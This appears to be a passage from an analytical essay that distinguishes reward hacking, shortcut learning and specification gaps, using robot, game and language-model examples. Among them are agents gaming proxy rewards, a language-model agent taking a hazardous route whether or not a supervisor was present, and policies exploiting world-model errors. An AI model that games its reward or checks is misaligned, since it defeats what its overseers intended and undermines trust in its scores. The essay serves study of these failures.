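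Observers can identify task gaming from the instruction and the behaviour. If someone asks a household robot to clear the floor until the camera shows no toys, and the robot throws a blanket over the toys, it has gamed the task, whatever reward it trained on. Observers can't identify exploitation of a misspecified reward that way. The post describes it as a property of the model M, the reward R that it trained on, and the true reward R′ together. The two teams' cup robots, which differ only in R, support this description.

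Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating at a task can each occur without the other. A language model may learn to flatter people because its reward model scores flattery highly, without cheating at any task. Training on correct labels, or just on documents about reward hacking, can make a model more likely to game tasks. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits a misspecified reward. That seems sensible, because calling a cheating robot a reward hacker suggests that a misspecified reward caused the cheating, which nobody may have checked.

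However, the three-part formula needs a fourth part that specifies which runs count. R and R′ agree on the training runs but not on the deployment runs, so M, R and R′ alone don't determine whether the cup robot exploited its reward. The post's definition refers to high reward achieved during training. This is the reinforcement criterion, and by that criterion the cup robot would not count as exploiting its reward. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by making the environment an explicit part of their definition.

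### When the objective is settled in advance

Changing R′ can also mean that a behaviour no longer counts as gaming. If a benchmark designer cares only about the score, R′ is in effect the same as R, and no behaviour can do well on one and badly on the other. By that standard, a boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race has passed the test. For the same reason, the flipped brick could be a good sign to the algorithm testers whom Krakovna and colleagues describe. Popov and colleagues were also developing learning algorithms, but they wanted to find out whether a real arm could learn to stack bricks, so the flipped brick was a failure for them as well.

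Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end they put Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised experts before it proved pivotal. They write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That is right if we have only the behaviour and its novelty to go on. Once someone has fixed R′, though, we can easily distinguish them, because winning was the whole objective in Go, while height was only part of the objective in stacking.

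Some recent experiments fix R′ by writing it into the program. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares where a sensor detects no dirt, and the true reward is the number of patches that reach the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy reward, which is the maximum, and 0.0 on the true reward. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy reward and 3.6 on the true reward.

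A neural network trained on the proxy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It covered two patches and delivered none. Osei trained another network with demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. That network also scored 23 on the proxy, but it delivered two patches. A high proxy score therefore cannot identify gaming, even in a world this simple. The true reward identifies it with certainty because an equation defines that reward. The rugs might have been a good solution if a hotel manager had wanted the floor to look clean for the next ten minutes, but the experiment includes no one with that goal.

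Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a similar arrangement to test language models. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Each environment has an observed reward, and some also have a different, hidden reward that measures what the designers intended. In one environment, the quickest route crosses a hazardous area and a supervisor is sometimes absent. GPT-5-mini took that route whether or not the supervisor was there. It averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, out of a possible total of about 40 on each.

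Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming that appears without any training on the task. It meets the scoring criterion but not the reinforcement criterion, because these rewards weren't used to train the model. Task gaming is also a doubtful fit, because the prompts gave the grid and the available actions but no objective or reward. When they then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. The reinforcement criterion does apply in that experiment.

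They anticipated the objection that a model with no stated objective has nothing to game. In an environment where the agent should complete laps of a track, they told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to do so. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but a related reasoning model had reached 48.42 without being told anything. They conclude that the failure is not mainly due to unclear instructions. The comparison shows that the model was playing badly, but it is weaker evidence of gaming, because before the instruction the model scored badly on the observed reward too, getting −19.94 where about 50 was possible.

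Researchers can write the true reward into a program when it depends on dirt or laps. Laidlaw and colleagues had no equation for the quality of a language model's answers, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison, because they had found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack it too.

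## Shortcut, judged by the training distribution

A robot trained by imitation receives no reward, but it can still learn a shortcut. To identify one, we have to compare the training conditions with those in which the robot failed, and decide what it should have relied on.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is called overfitting. A shortcut works on both the training examples and new ones from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works.

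In their pictures of stars and moons, shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) are at least three rules that work on new examples made the same way as the training set. A test that varies the sizes makes pixel counting fail but not the positional rule, as long as the stars and moons stay in their usual corners. Someone who ran only that test would have no evidence that the positional rule was a shortcut.

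Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution and be hard for most current models. White noise differs clearly from the photographs a network was trained on, but it has no right answer.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a version for robots. They treat the robot's observation, x, as the product of many factors, such as the background, the camera's viewpoint, the objects on the table and the instruction. The task-relevant factors, u, determine the right action y. All the others are task-irrelevant and go into v. Correct behaviour therefore satisfies

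p(y | x) = p(y | u)

and a policy π takes a shortcut when its choice of action also depends on v:

π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u)

A shortcut is possible if u and v were dependent in training, that is, if p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v). For example, they would be dependent if the operator switched on a lamp only for the middle drawer.

Such correlations are hard to avoid in the pooled datasets used to train general-purpose robot policies. One widely used dataset, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes that separate teams recorded with their own robots in their own surroundings. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one. The background therefore identifies the sub-dataset, which narrows down the task. In a simulator, the researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel.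 All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different sub-dataset.

Their measure of the correlation is a normalised form of mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

I(u, v) is the number of bits you learn about one factor from knowing the other, and the entropy H is the number of bits needed to specify a factor. Ī runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each factor determines the other).

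Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and suppose that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from and nothing more, which is exactly 1 bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u in the pooled data is its average entropy within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which of them it is, and the same goes for v. Substituting these values gives

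Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

Variety within each sub-dataset makes the shortcut less useful without removing it. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to ⅓. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but four tasks remain possible, so a policy that ignored the instruction would guess the right task only a quarter of the time.

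Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for sub-datasets that overlap:

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

S adds up the probabilities, in both sub-datasets, of every task and viewpoint they share. It is 0 when they share nothing and 4 when they share everything. At 4, the limit on Ī is 0, which can be too low. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two tasks, but one records 90% of its episodes with the left camera and 90% with the first task, while the other records 90% with the right camera and 90% with the second task. S is 4, yet Ī is about 0.32. The proof in effect assumes that shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both sub-datasets. The advice to make datasets overlap still seems sound, but the frequencies have to match as well.

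### A viewpoint that overrode the instruction

To see the effect on a physical arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A camera on the left recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, and a camera on the right recorded 20 of placing a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration.

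They then swapped the pairing, for example by asking for the snack bag while the policy received images from the left camera. The arm often went for the tissue bag. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 if the arm tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The scores averaged 0.6, and the arm completed the requested task in 20% of trials.

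Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, lowered the shortcut score to 0 and raised the success rate to 75%. With synthetic images that showed each original demonstration from the other camera's position, the shortcut score was 0.15 and the success rate was 55%. Each condition had only 10 trials, but the third-object result is still good evidence about the cause, because the extra demonstrations never showed the test cases, in which the bags were seen from the "wrong" camera. They only gave the policy examples in which the viewpoint changed and the task stayed the same.

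More systematic tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In each of ten tasks, an arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started, which the instruction named. Xing and colleagues used 200 demonstrations per task, pairing one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions and a second range with a second set. They trained three policies: π0, a smaller one called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, none of the policies succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised all three success rates above zero, and the shortcut scores fell before the policies began to succeed. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

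Variety can also make matters worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The formula accounts for this, since Ī rises from about 0.46, with two viewpoints covering five tasks each, to 1, with ten viewpoints matched one to one with ten tasks.

### Who sorts the factors?

The 40 demonstrations with the two bags fit "follow the instruction" and "go by the camera" equally well. The formula for Ī does not distinguish them either, because its value stays the same when u and v are swapped. Xing and colleagues put the instruction in u and the viewpoint in v because they know what instructions are for.

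The viewpoint would be task-relevant if the two cameras belonged to two packing stations, one for tissues and one for snacks, and the instructions came from ordering software that often mixed up the two products. A policy that obeyed the instruction would then be taking the shortcut, and the arm that went for the tissue bag would be doing the task correctly.

Xing and colleagues classify object position differently even across their own experiments. In LIBERO, the bowl's position counts as task-relevant. In another experiment, on the real arm with a banana and a watermelon, they list the objects' positions among the irrelevant factors. Position is irrelevant to which fruit the arm should take, but it affects the movement needed to reach that fruit, so by the formal definition it should be in u. Whether a factor is relevant depends partly on how finely we describe the action.

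The robot that always puts its cup at place A shows that the two definitions of a shortcut can disagree. If the arm makes the same movement whatever its camera shows, its action does not depend on v, or on anything else in the scene. Xing and colleagues' inequality is then not satisfied, and the robot's fault is that it ignores u, the position of the tray. The bolted tray could not even be correlated with anything, because it never moved. By the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, it still takes a shortcut. (If the arm instead used its camera to find the painted rectangle, it would satisfy both definitions.)

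The label is still not arbitrary, because an experiment can show whether the policy depends on the viewpoint, as one did for π0. But someone must first sort the factors and choose the test conditions, and the training data do not determine how to sort the factors.

### Whether an imitator can game anything

π0 learned from demonstrations, so it had no training reward to game, unless we count its loss as a reward with the sign reversed.

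This changes little for the two bags. A policy that relied on the camera would have matched the demonstrations and earned a high reward in training. Scoring the swapped pairing would first require a demonstration, in which a person following the instruction would take the snack bag. Compared with that demonstration, reaching for the tissue bag has a large loss and therefore a low reward, so the failure does not meet the scoring criterion for proxy gaming.

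Other imitators can also score well on the proxy and badly on what their makers wanted. Suppose that a wheeled robot learns from drivers who steer around a box, half to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1), and that the loss is the mean squared difference from the driver's action. A policy that always steers left has an average loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while one that drives straight ahead (0) has an average loss of 1. Minimising the loss therefore produces a robot that hits the box, even though its training data covered this situation.

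This is an odd case of gaming, though, because the robot may not have hit anything during training. Even if we call the loss a reward, this case differs from the one with the bags. Here the loss is a poor measure of good driving, whereas with the bags it was a reasonable measure but the data left out the combinations that mattered.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The two bags do fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any system trained with a scoring function, including one trained by imitation. In the new conditions, the system must still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour must fail to achieve that goal and be consistent with another goal that also fitted the training data. They count a capability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. In one of their examples, which involves no reinforcement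 learning, they showed a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more mathematical test, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions in a run). One is that an agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that a device was following a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Averaging over possible rewards and possible devices gives the probabilities p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new conditions is low and, on average,

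p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and a 0.07 probability for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Computing the averages requires deciding beforehand how likely each reward and each device is, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

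Shortcuts and goal misgeneralisation overlap a good deal, but neither category contains the other. Shah and colleagues treat a skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs as having the unintended goal of detecting rulers. An arm that depended on a lamp, however, might freeze when the lamp was off, in which case it would be relying on a shortcut without competently pursuing the wrong goal.

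The reverse happens in a maze from Langosco and colleagues, where an agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Keys are relevant to opening chests, but the agent wrongly treated them as worth having in themselves.

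### The coin and the gem

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it earned 10 points. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. (Later tests in the same paper examined whether the agent was making for the end wall or just moving right.)

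They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. The reward was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the training distribution. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Some tasks need more variety. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept going by location until the region was quite large.

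The two groups differ slightly on how completely the original CoinRun agent ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues found that it scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

The rewarded goal in CoinRun is clear because the coin is still there at test time. It is less clear in another of the paper's mazes, where an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

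Whether that was a failure depends on what the agent was meant to collect. Langosco and colleagues write that it is goal misgeneralisation "if" the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. If it was meant to collect yellow things, it was right 89% of the time, and its visits to the red line were the errors. If it was meant to collect only yellow lines, the maze contained nothing it was meant to collect. The 89% figure shows that the agent went by colour more than by shape, whatever the designer intended, but calling either one the shortcut also requires a well-defined intended solution.

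### Training inside a world model

A policy can practise inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. "Training distribution" can then mean either the recordings the world model learned from or the imagined situations the policy practised in.

Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained the policy entirely inside that model. A setting called temperature controlled how random the predictions were.

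| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost indefinitely in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averages 210. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their agent had found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. Monsters in the real game did not react that way. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the trick less reliable and the policies better at the real game, up to a point.

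If the training distribution is the set of imagined games, this is a shortcut, since the policy does well in further imagined games and fails when conditions change. If it is the recordings, the label fits badly. A shortcut is supposed to pass ordinary tests drawn from the training distribution, but the recordings came from the real game, where the policy never worked. Ha and Schmidhuber use the term to mean the recordings. They explain that the model's predictions were wrong in the states the policy visited because those states were "away from the training distribution".

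Proxy gaming also fits, because the policy received those 2,086 points in training. The scoring rule, one point per step survived, was correct, but the world model determined when the player died. We could count its predictions of death as part of the reward, in which case the reward was faulty, or as part of the environment. The same choice arises with the evolved radio.

Robots now train this way too. For *World4RL* (2025), researchers recorded 150 runs per task on a real arm, 50 each from human experts, an existing policy and random movement. They trained a world model on these runs, improved the policy entirely inside that model and then tested it on the arm. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The world model may show a gripper lifting an object when the real gripper would have missed, and training then reinforces the movement that led to the false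 success.

World models often learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which *VLAW* (2026) identifies as a source of over-optimism. If a closing gripper is nearly always followed by a rising object in the recordings, a world model can learn the shortcut of predicting the lift from the closing alone, whether or not the gripper holds the object. A policy that learns to close its gripper on nothing is then exploiting the faulty prediction, which looks more like proxy gaming. Both labels can therefore be correct for the same failed grasp, because "shortcut" describes the world model and "proxy gaming" describes the policy.

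*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this error by comparing predicted and actual success rates for 24 combinations of task, policy and setting. The baseline predictions were off by 12.92 percentage points on average and tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps. The paper's own model reduced the error to 7.08 points. A direct remedy is to include failures in the recordings, as *WorldGuide* (2026) does with simulated mistakes and the failed attempts of half-trained policies.

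Failures collected in advance may not be enough, because as the policy learns, it starts to act in ways that the recordings do not contain. Jiang and colleagues therefore stop partway through training, record the improved policy acting outside the world model, and retrain the model on the new recordings. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses a similar cycle. On a real Franka arm, Jiang and colleagues' method raised the average success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while an earlier method of training in imagination reached 64.5%. Their system also used a different video model and began many imagined runs near the moments where the policy tended to fail, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the retraining contributed.

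Retraining brings the recordings closer to what the policy now does, so the choice between the two distributions matters less, though they still differ. *DexWAC* (2026), a study of robot hands, reports that 50 recorded runs per task cannot cover every way fingers and objects might touch. Training in imagination raised average success only from 65.50% to 67.75%, and the paper warns that longer training may increasingly exploit the model's errors. The problem was worst when the system generated several proposals and chose the one rated highest by its critic, a network that estimates future reward. This favours the proposals that the critic overrates most.

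## Specification gap, judged by unstated intent

"Specification gap" is the least settled of the three terms. Reward hacking and shortcuts have formal definitions, which sometimes disagree, but anyone can apply them to a reward program or a set of recordings. A specification gap is a question the specification leaves unanswered, so we have to judge what a robot did there against an intent that nobody wrote down.

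The word "specification" adds to the difficulty because it has several meanings. Rudner and Toner use it for the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want, and mention that it can also refer to the choice of model. Safety engineers usually use it to mean a document.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Misspecification means that the reward is wrong in some way, as when the Lego arm earned points for flipping a brick. Underspecification means that the reward leaves something undecided. Suppose someone wants the numbers x = 4 and y = 6, and asks a solver for any pair that satisfies an equation. The equation x + y = 12 is misspecified, because the wanted pair doesn't satisfy it. The equation x + y = 10 is correct but underspecified, because 1 and 9 also satisfy it, and a solver that returns them has made no mistake. Adding the equation y − x = 2 would leave the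 wanted pair as the only solution.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the idea to a whole training pipeline (the model, data and procedure). A pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They ran each pipeline repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, and then put the resulting predictors through stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis, predictors that scored nearly the same on ordinary test data behaved differently in the stress tests.

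They contrast this with what they call structural failure. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so even the best possible predictor on those data had to use the ink, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. In an underspecified pipeline, a predictor that ignores the misleading feature can score just as well, and training may or may not find it. Differences between seeds are therefore good evidence of underspecification, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because an algorithm strongly biased toward one predictor could pick it every time.

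An underspecified pipeline is not quite the same as a specification gap. With the cup and the bolted tray, the rule that rewards "cup in tray" determines where the cup should go if the tray moves. The pipeline is still underspecified, because always using place A gets the same reward in training. The arm whose sensors report only the gripper's position relative to the tray would learn to follow the tray whatever the seed, so its pipeline is barely underspecified. But the designer still hasn't decided what should happen when a cleaner pushes the tray aside for a minute.

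Rewards written as programs raise a further difficulty. A program returns a number for every state it can read, so taken literally it leaves no case undecided. The rectangle rule, for example, returns 1 for a cup on the bare table at A. Whether we call that a wrong answer or a missing one depends on whether we think anybody meant the rule to cover that state.

### How much "task specification" covers

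Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include auxiliary rewards, so in their sense most proxy gaming also involves a specification gap. They note that a fuller description of the stacking task would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The flipped block meets neither condition, so we can describe the faulty reward as incomplete.

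Listing what the designers left out works less well for the boat that went in circles instead of finishing its race. The designers had added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the boat could get more reward by circling than by finishing. A list of omissions would miss this problem because it came from something they added.

If the training environment is part of the specification, many shortcuts are also specification gaps. No demonstration for the two bags showed the snack bag from the left camera, and no CoinRun training level had the coin away from the right-hand end. The inked photographs are an exception, because they did favour one answer, the wrong one.

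Krakovna and colleagues use the term broadly for a good reason, which is to separate the design of tasks from the design of learning algorithms. They attribute specification gaming to the task and not to "any flaw in the RL algorithm". But the term then includes most proxy gaming and most shortcuts, so it can't serve as a third label beside them.

### Older distinctions in safety engineering

Safety engineers had to deal with faulty specifications long before anyone trained a robot with a reward model. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that builds on committee work begun in 1980, defines a system's function as what the system is intended to do. The functional specification only describes that function. A system can therefore fail either by departing from the specification or by complying with one that did not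 describe the function adequately.

So a robot that does exactly what a faulty specification requires has still failed. Avižienis and colleagues allow for faults of omission and commission, which roughly match underspecification and misspecification. Their examples include unwarranted assumptions and typographical mistakes. They add that people may recognise a failure only after it has happened, perhaps through its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable".

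The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) makes a different distinction in ISO 21448, its guidance on the safety of driver assistance and automated driving. The guidance covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The cause may be an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on technical capability such as the range of a sensor. In one example of the first, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the sign was never in the specification. ISO uses the phrase "specification gaps" for this case. In an example of the second, the emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

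Some robot failures fall under the category of insufficient performance and fit none of the three labels. An arm that drops a cup because its gripper is too weak has not gamed a proxy or taken a shortcut, and everyone may have agreed on what it should do.

ISO and Avižienis and colleagues disagree about intent, however. ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", so in its vocabulary nobody can intend something they left out of the specification. ISO can still call a specification insufficient if, once some triggering condition occurs, it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. This test doesn't require knowing what the designer had in mind, which helps when deciding whether a car is safe to sell. It helps less with a cup on a bare table, where the failure annoys somebody but puts nobody in danger.

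In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define a "semantic gap" as the difference between the implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. They attribute the gap to surroundings that are too complex and changeable to describe in full, systems that are themselves complex and unpredictable, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, when a human driver can no longer take over, the specification has to cover what the car should do even when no option is completely safe.

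Burton and colleagues think machine learning mostly moves this problem. A network can learn from examples what nobody can write down, but engineers must show afterwards that the learned behaviour meets the intent, and for that they still need to know the intent. It is more dependable to limit the situations a system can face, for instance by keeping a car to mapped streets or certain stretches of highway. For the cup robot, this would mean leaving the tray bolted down after training. Fewer unanswered questions would then come up, but the robot would be less useful.

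*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers check conventional critical systems. In the intent step, they check the specification against the requirements, which state what the system should bring about in the world. In the correctness step, they check the finished system against the specification. Both steps compare things people have already written or built, so even the intent step does not check what the designer had in mind but never stated. Before either step, somebody has to show that the requirements are adequate for the system's surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that working out the assumptions about those surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. "The tray does not move" would be one of those assumptions.

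### A humanoid that slid on its hips

A simulated humanoid shows how a wish can depend on a line of code that was there mainly for another reason. The task is a common test for learning algorithms. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for one version, gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The reward at each step is

5 (while "healthy") + 1.25 × forward speed − costs

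where the costs penalise large joint torques and hard contacts. "Healthy" means that the torso is at a height between 1.0 and 2.0. By default, the run ends as soon as the torso leaves that range. The formula has no term for feet or for posture.

Dharna and colleagues explain why such reset rules exist. A robot that has fallen can rarely do anything useful, so ending the run saves computing time. Ending the run also makes learning easier. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor until the run ends, the penalties for thrashing lower the algorithm's estimate of the earlier good steps.

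Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a collection of gaits that were both fast and different from one another. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. For foot i, the measure was

mᵢ = (1/T) · Σ δᵢ(sₜ)

where T is the number of steps in the run and δᵢ(sₜ) is 1 if the foot is touching the ground at step t and 0 otherwise. The two measures define a grid, and the algorithm looks for the fastest gait it can find for each cell. One fast jumping gait, for example, had the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

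Batra's team later told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed the height rule on purpose to see what would happen. They had assumed that values near zero for both feet were impossible, because nobody can walk without touching the ground. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

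The reset rule had kept the robot upright, although its main purpose was to make training efficient. Small details of such rules can matter a great deal. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports trying two on a humanoid. The first ended the run if the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the second if the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. If the head-to-feet distance is measured in a straight line, a robot stretched out on the floor would trigger the second rule but not the first.

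In the Farama version, a bug could have had a similar effect. Until version 5, the simulator paid the 5 "healthy" points at every step, even to a robot on the floor. With the reset switched off, standing up therefore earned nothing extra. Since the correction, a robot sliding on its hips loses 5 points per step, and would have to move 4 metres per second faster than an upright one to make up for it, leaving the costs aside. (Batra and colleagues may have used different settings.)

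It is reasonable to call the slide proxy gaming if the intended objective was upright walking, because the robot earned reward for forward speed and got it by sliding. But Batra and colleagues' algorithm searched for the fastest gait in every cell of a grid, and one cell was for gaits in which neither foot touches the ground. Sliding on the hips is a valid entry for that cell. The slide was a failure only if the team wanted the cell to stay empty, rather than merely expecting it to.

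### Three readings of unstated intent

An unstated intent could be what the designers had in mind while building the robot, what they would have said if asked beforehand, or what they say after seeing the result. These three hardly differ for the flipped brick. The designers pictured one brick on top of another, would surely have rejected a flipped brick if anyone had suggested it, and did reject it when they saw it.

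Batra and colleagues had a belief about what the humanoid could do, but believing that a behaviour is impossible does not tell us whether a person would object to it. If they had heard about the slide beforehand, they might have welcomed it as another gait for the collection, while an engineer who needed a robot to climb stairs would have rejected it. They later described the slide as a surprise, not as a complaint. Dharna and colleagues call the same behaviour an exploit.

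The most literal reading of "intent", what the designer had in mind, is too narrow. Hardly any designer pictures strange cases in advance, such as a humanoid on its hips or hide-and-seek agents running away forever behind a wall they have taken, so nearly every surprising failure would fall outside intent on this reading.

Asking what they would have said beforehand covers far more, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. If asked "Where should the cup go if the tray moves?", the designer would probably have said "in the tray", yet the same designer preferred place A in 60 cases out of 100 when shown the recordings. A more detailed question that mentioned the cleaner and the person waiting at A might have got a different answer. But nobody can ask every detailed question about surroundings that can't be fully described.

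After the event, the designer knows exactly what happened. But their answer about what they wanted may be a new decision, and the robot's behaviour may have influenced it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. If those users later say they are happy with where they went, that is poor evidence that the system did what they originally wanted.

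It also matters whom we ask. Burton and colleagues point out that users' intentions can change over time, and ISO notes that the behaviour a developer specifies may not match what the driver expects. The developer may therefore consider a question settled when the driver does not.

Sometimes there seems to be a fact about what someone intended in a case they never considered. A person who asks a robot to bring a full cup of tea has probably never thought about the robot pouring the tea out first to make the cup lighter. They would still object to it, whether we asked them before or after and however we phrased the question. They wanted to drink the tea, so their wish already covered the case.

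In the moved-tray case, by contrast, the designer wanted the cup in the tray and also wanted it where people would pick it up. These wishes never conflicted while the tray was bolted down, and the designer had no ranking of them, even an unstated one. When the designer's answer about which matters more changes with the wording of the question or with who is waiting, the designer seems to be deciding on the spot rather than reporting an earlier preference.

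A rough test is to ask about the intent at different times and in different words. If the answers agree, as with the tea, it makes sense to say that the robot went against an intent that already existed. If they keep changing, the designer's wishes are incomplete too, and calling the robot's behaviour a failure means deciding now what the designer wants. Being asked can itself make people form a view, and they might all form the same one, but the test still separates two kinds of case that the phrase "unstated intent" covers. Avižienis and colleagues write that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, which fits the tea because the intent was already there, while the tray is better described as "disputable".

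### Move 37

Welcome surprises raise the same problem. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind explains that AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a move that Go players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought that the person placing the stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers that the colleague narrating the match was surprised, and that the people in the room were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold.

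For a while, even people who had helped build the program could not say whether the move was good. Many strong players, if asked beforehand, would probably have said that a good program should not play it. Nobody could have intended this move, because nobody knew it was worth playing.

The move was still welcome because it helped AlphaGo win. Players used the third and fourth lines because they believed that this was how to win, and they gave up that belief when it turned out to be too narrow. Their goal was still to win, but Silver says that they now consider the move reasonable.

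Staying upright might be a human habit that the humanoid's faster method of moving makes unnecessary, like the advice about the fifth line. It might equally be part of what people want from a walking robot, like keeping the tea in the cup. The robot's movements are the same in both cases, and no rulebook covers the question.

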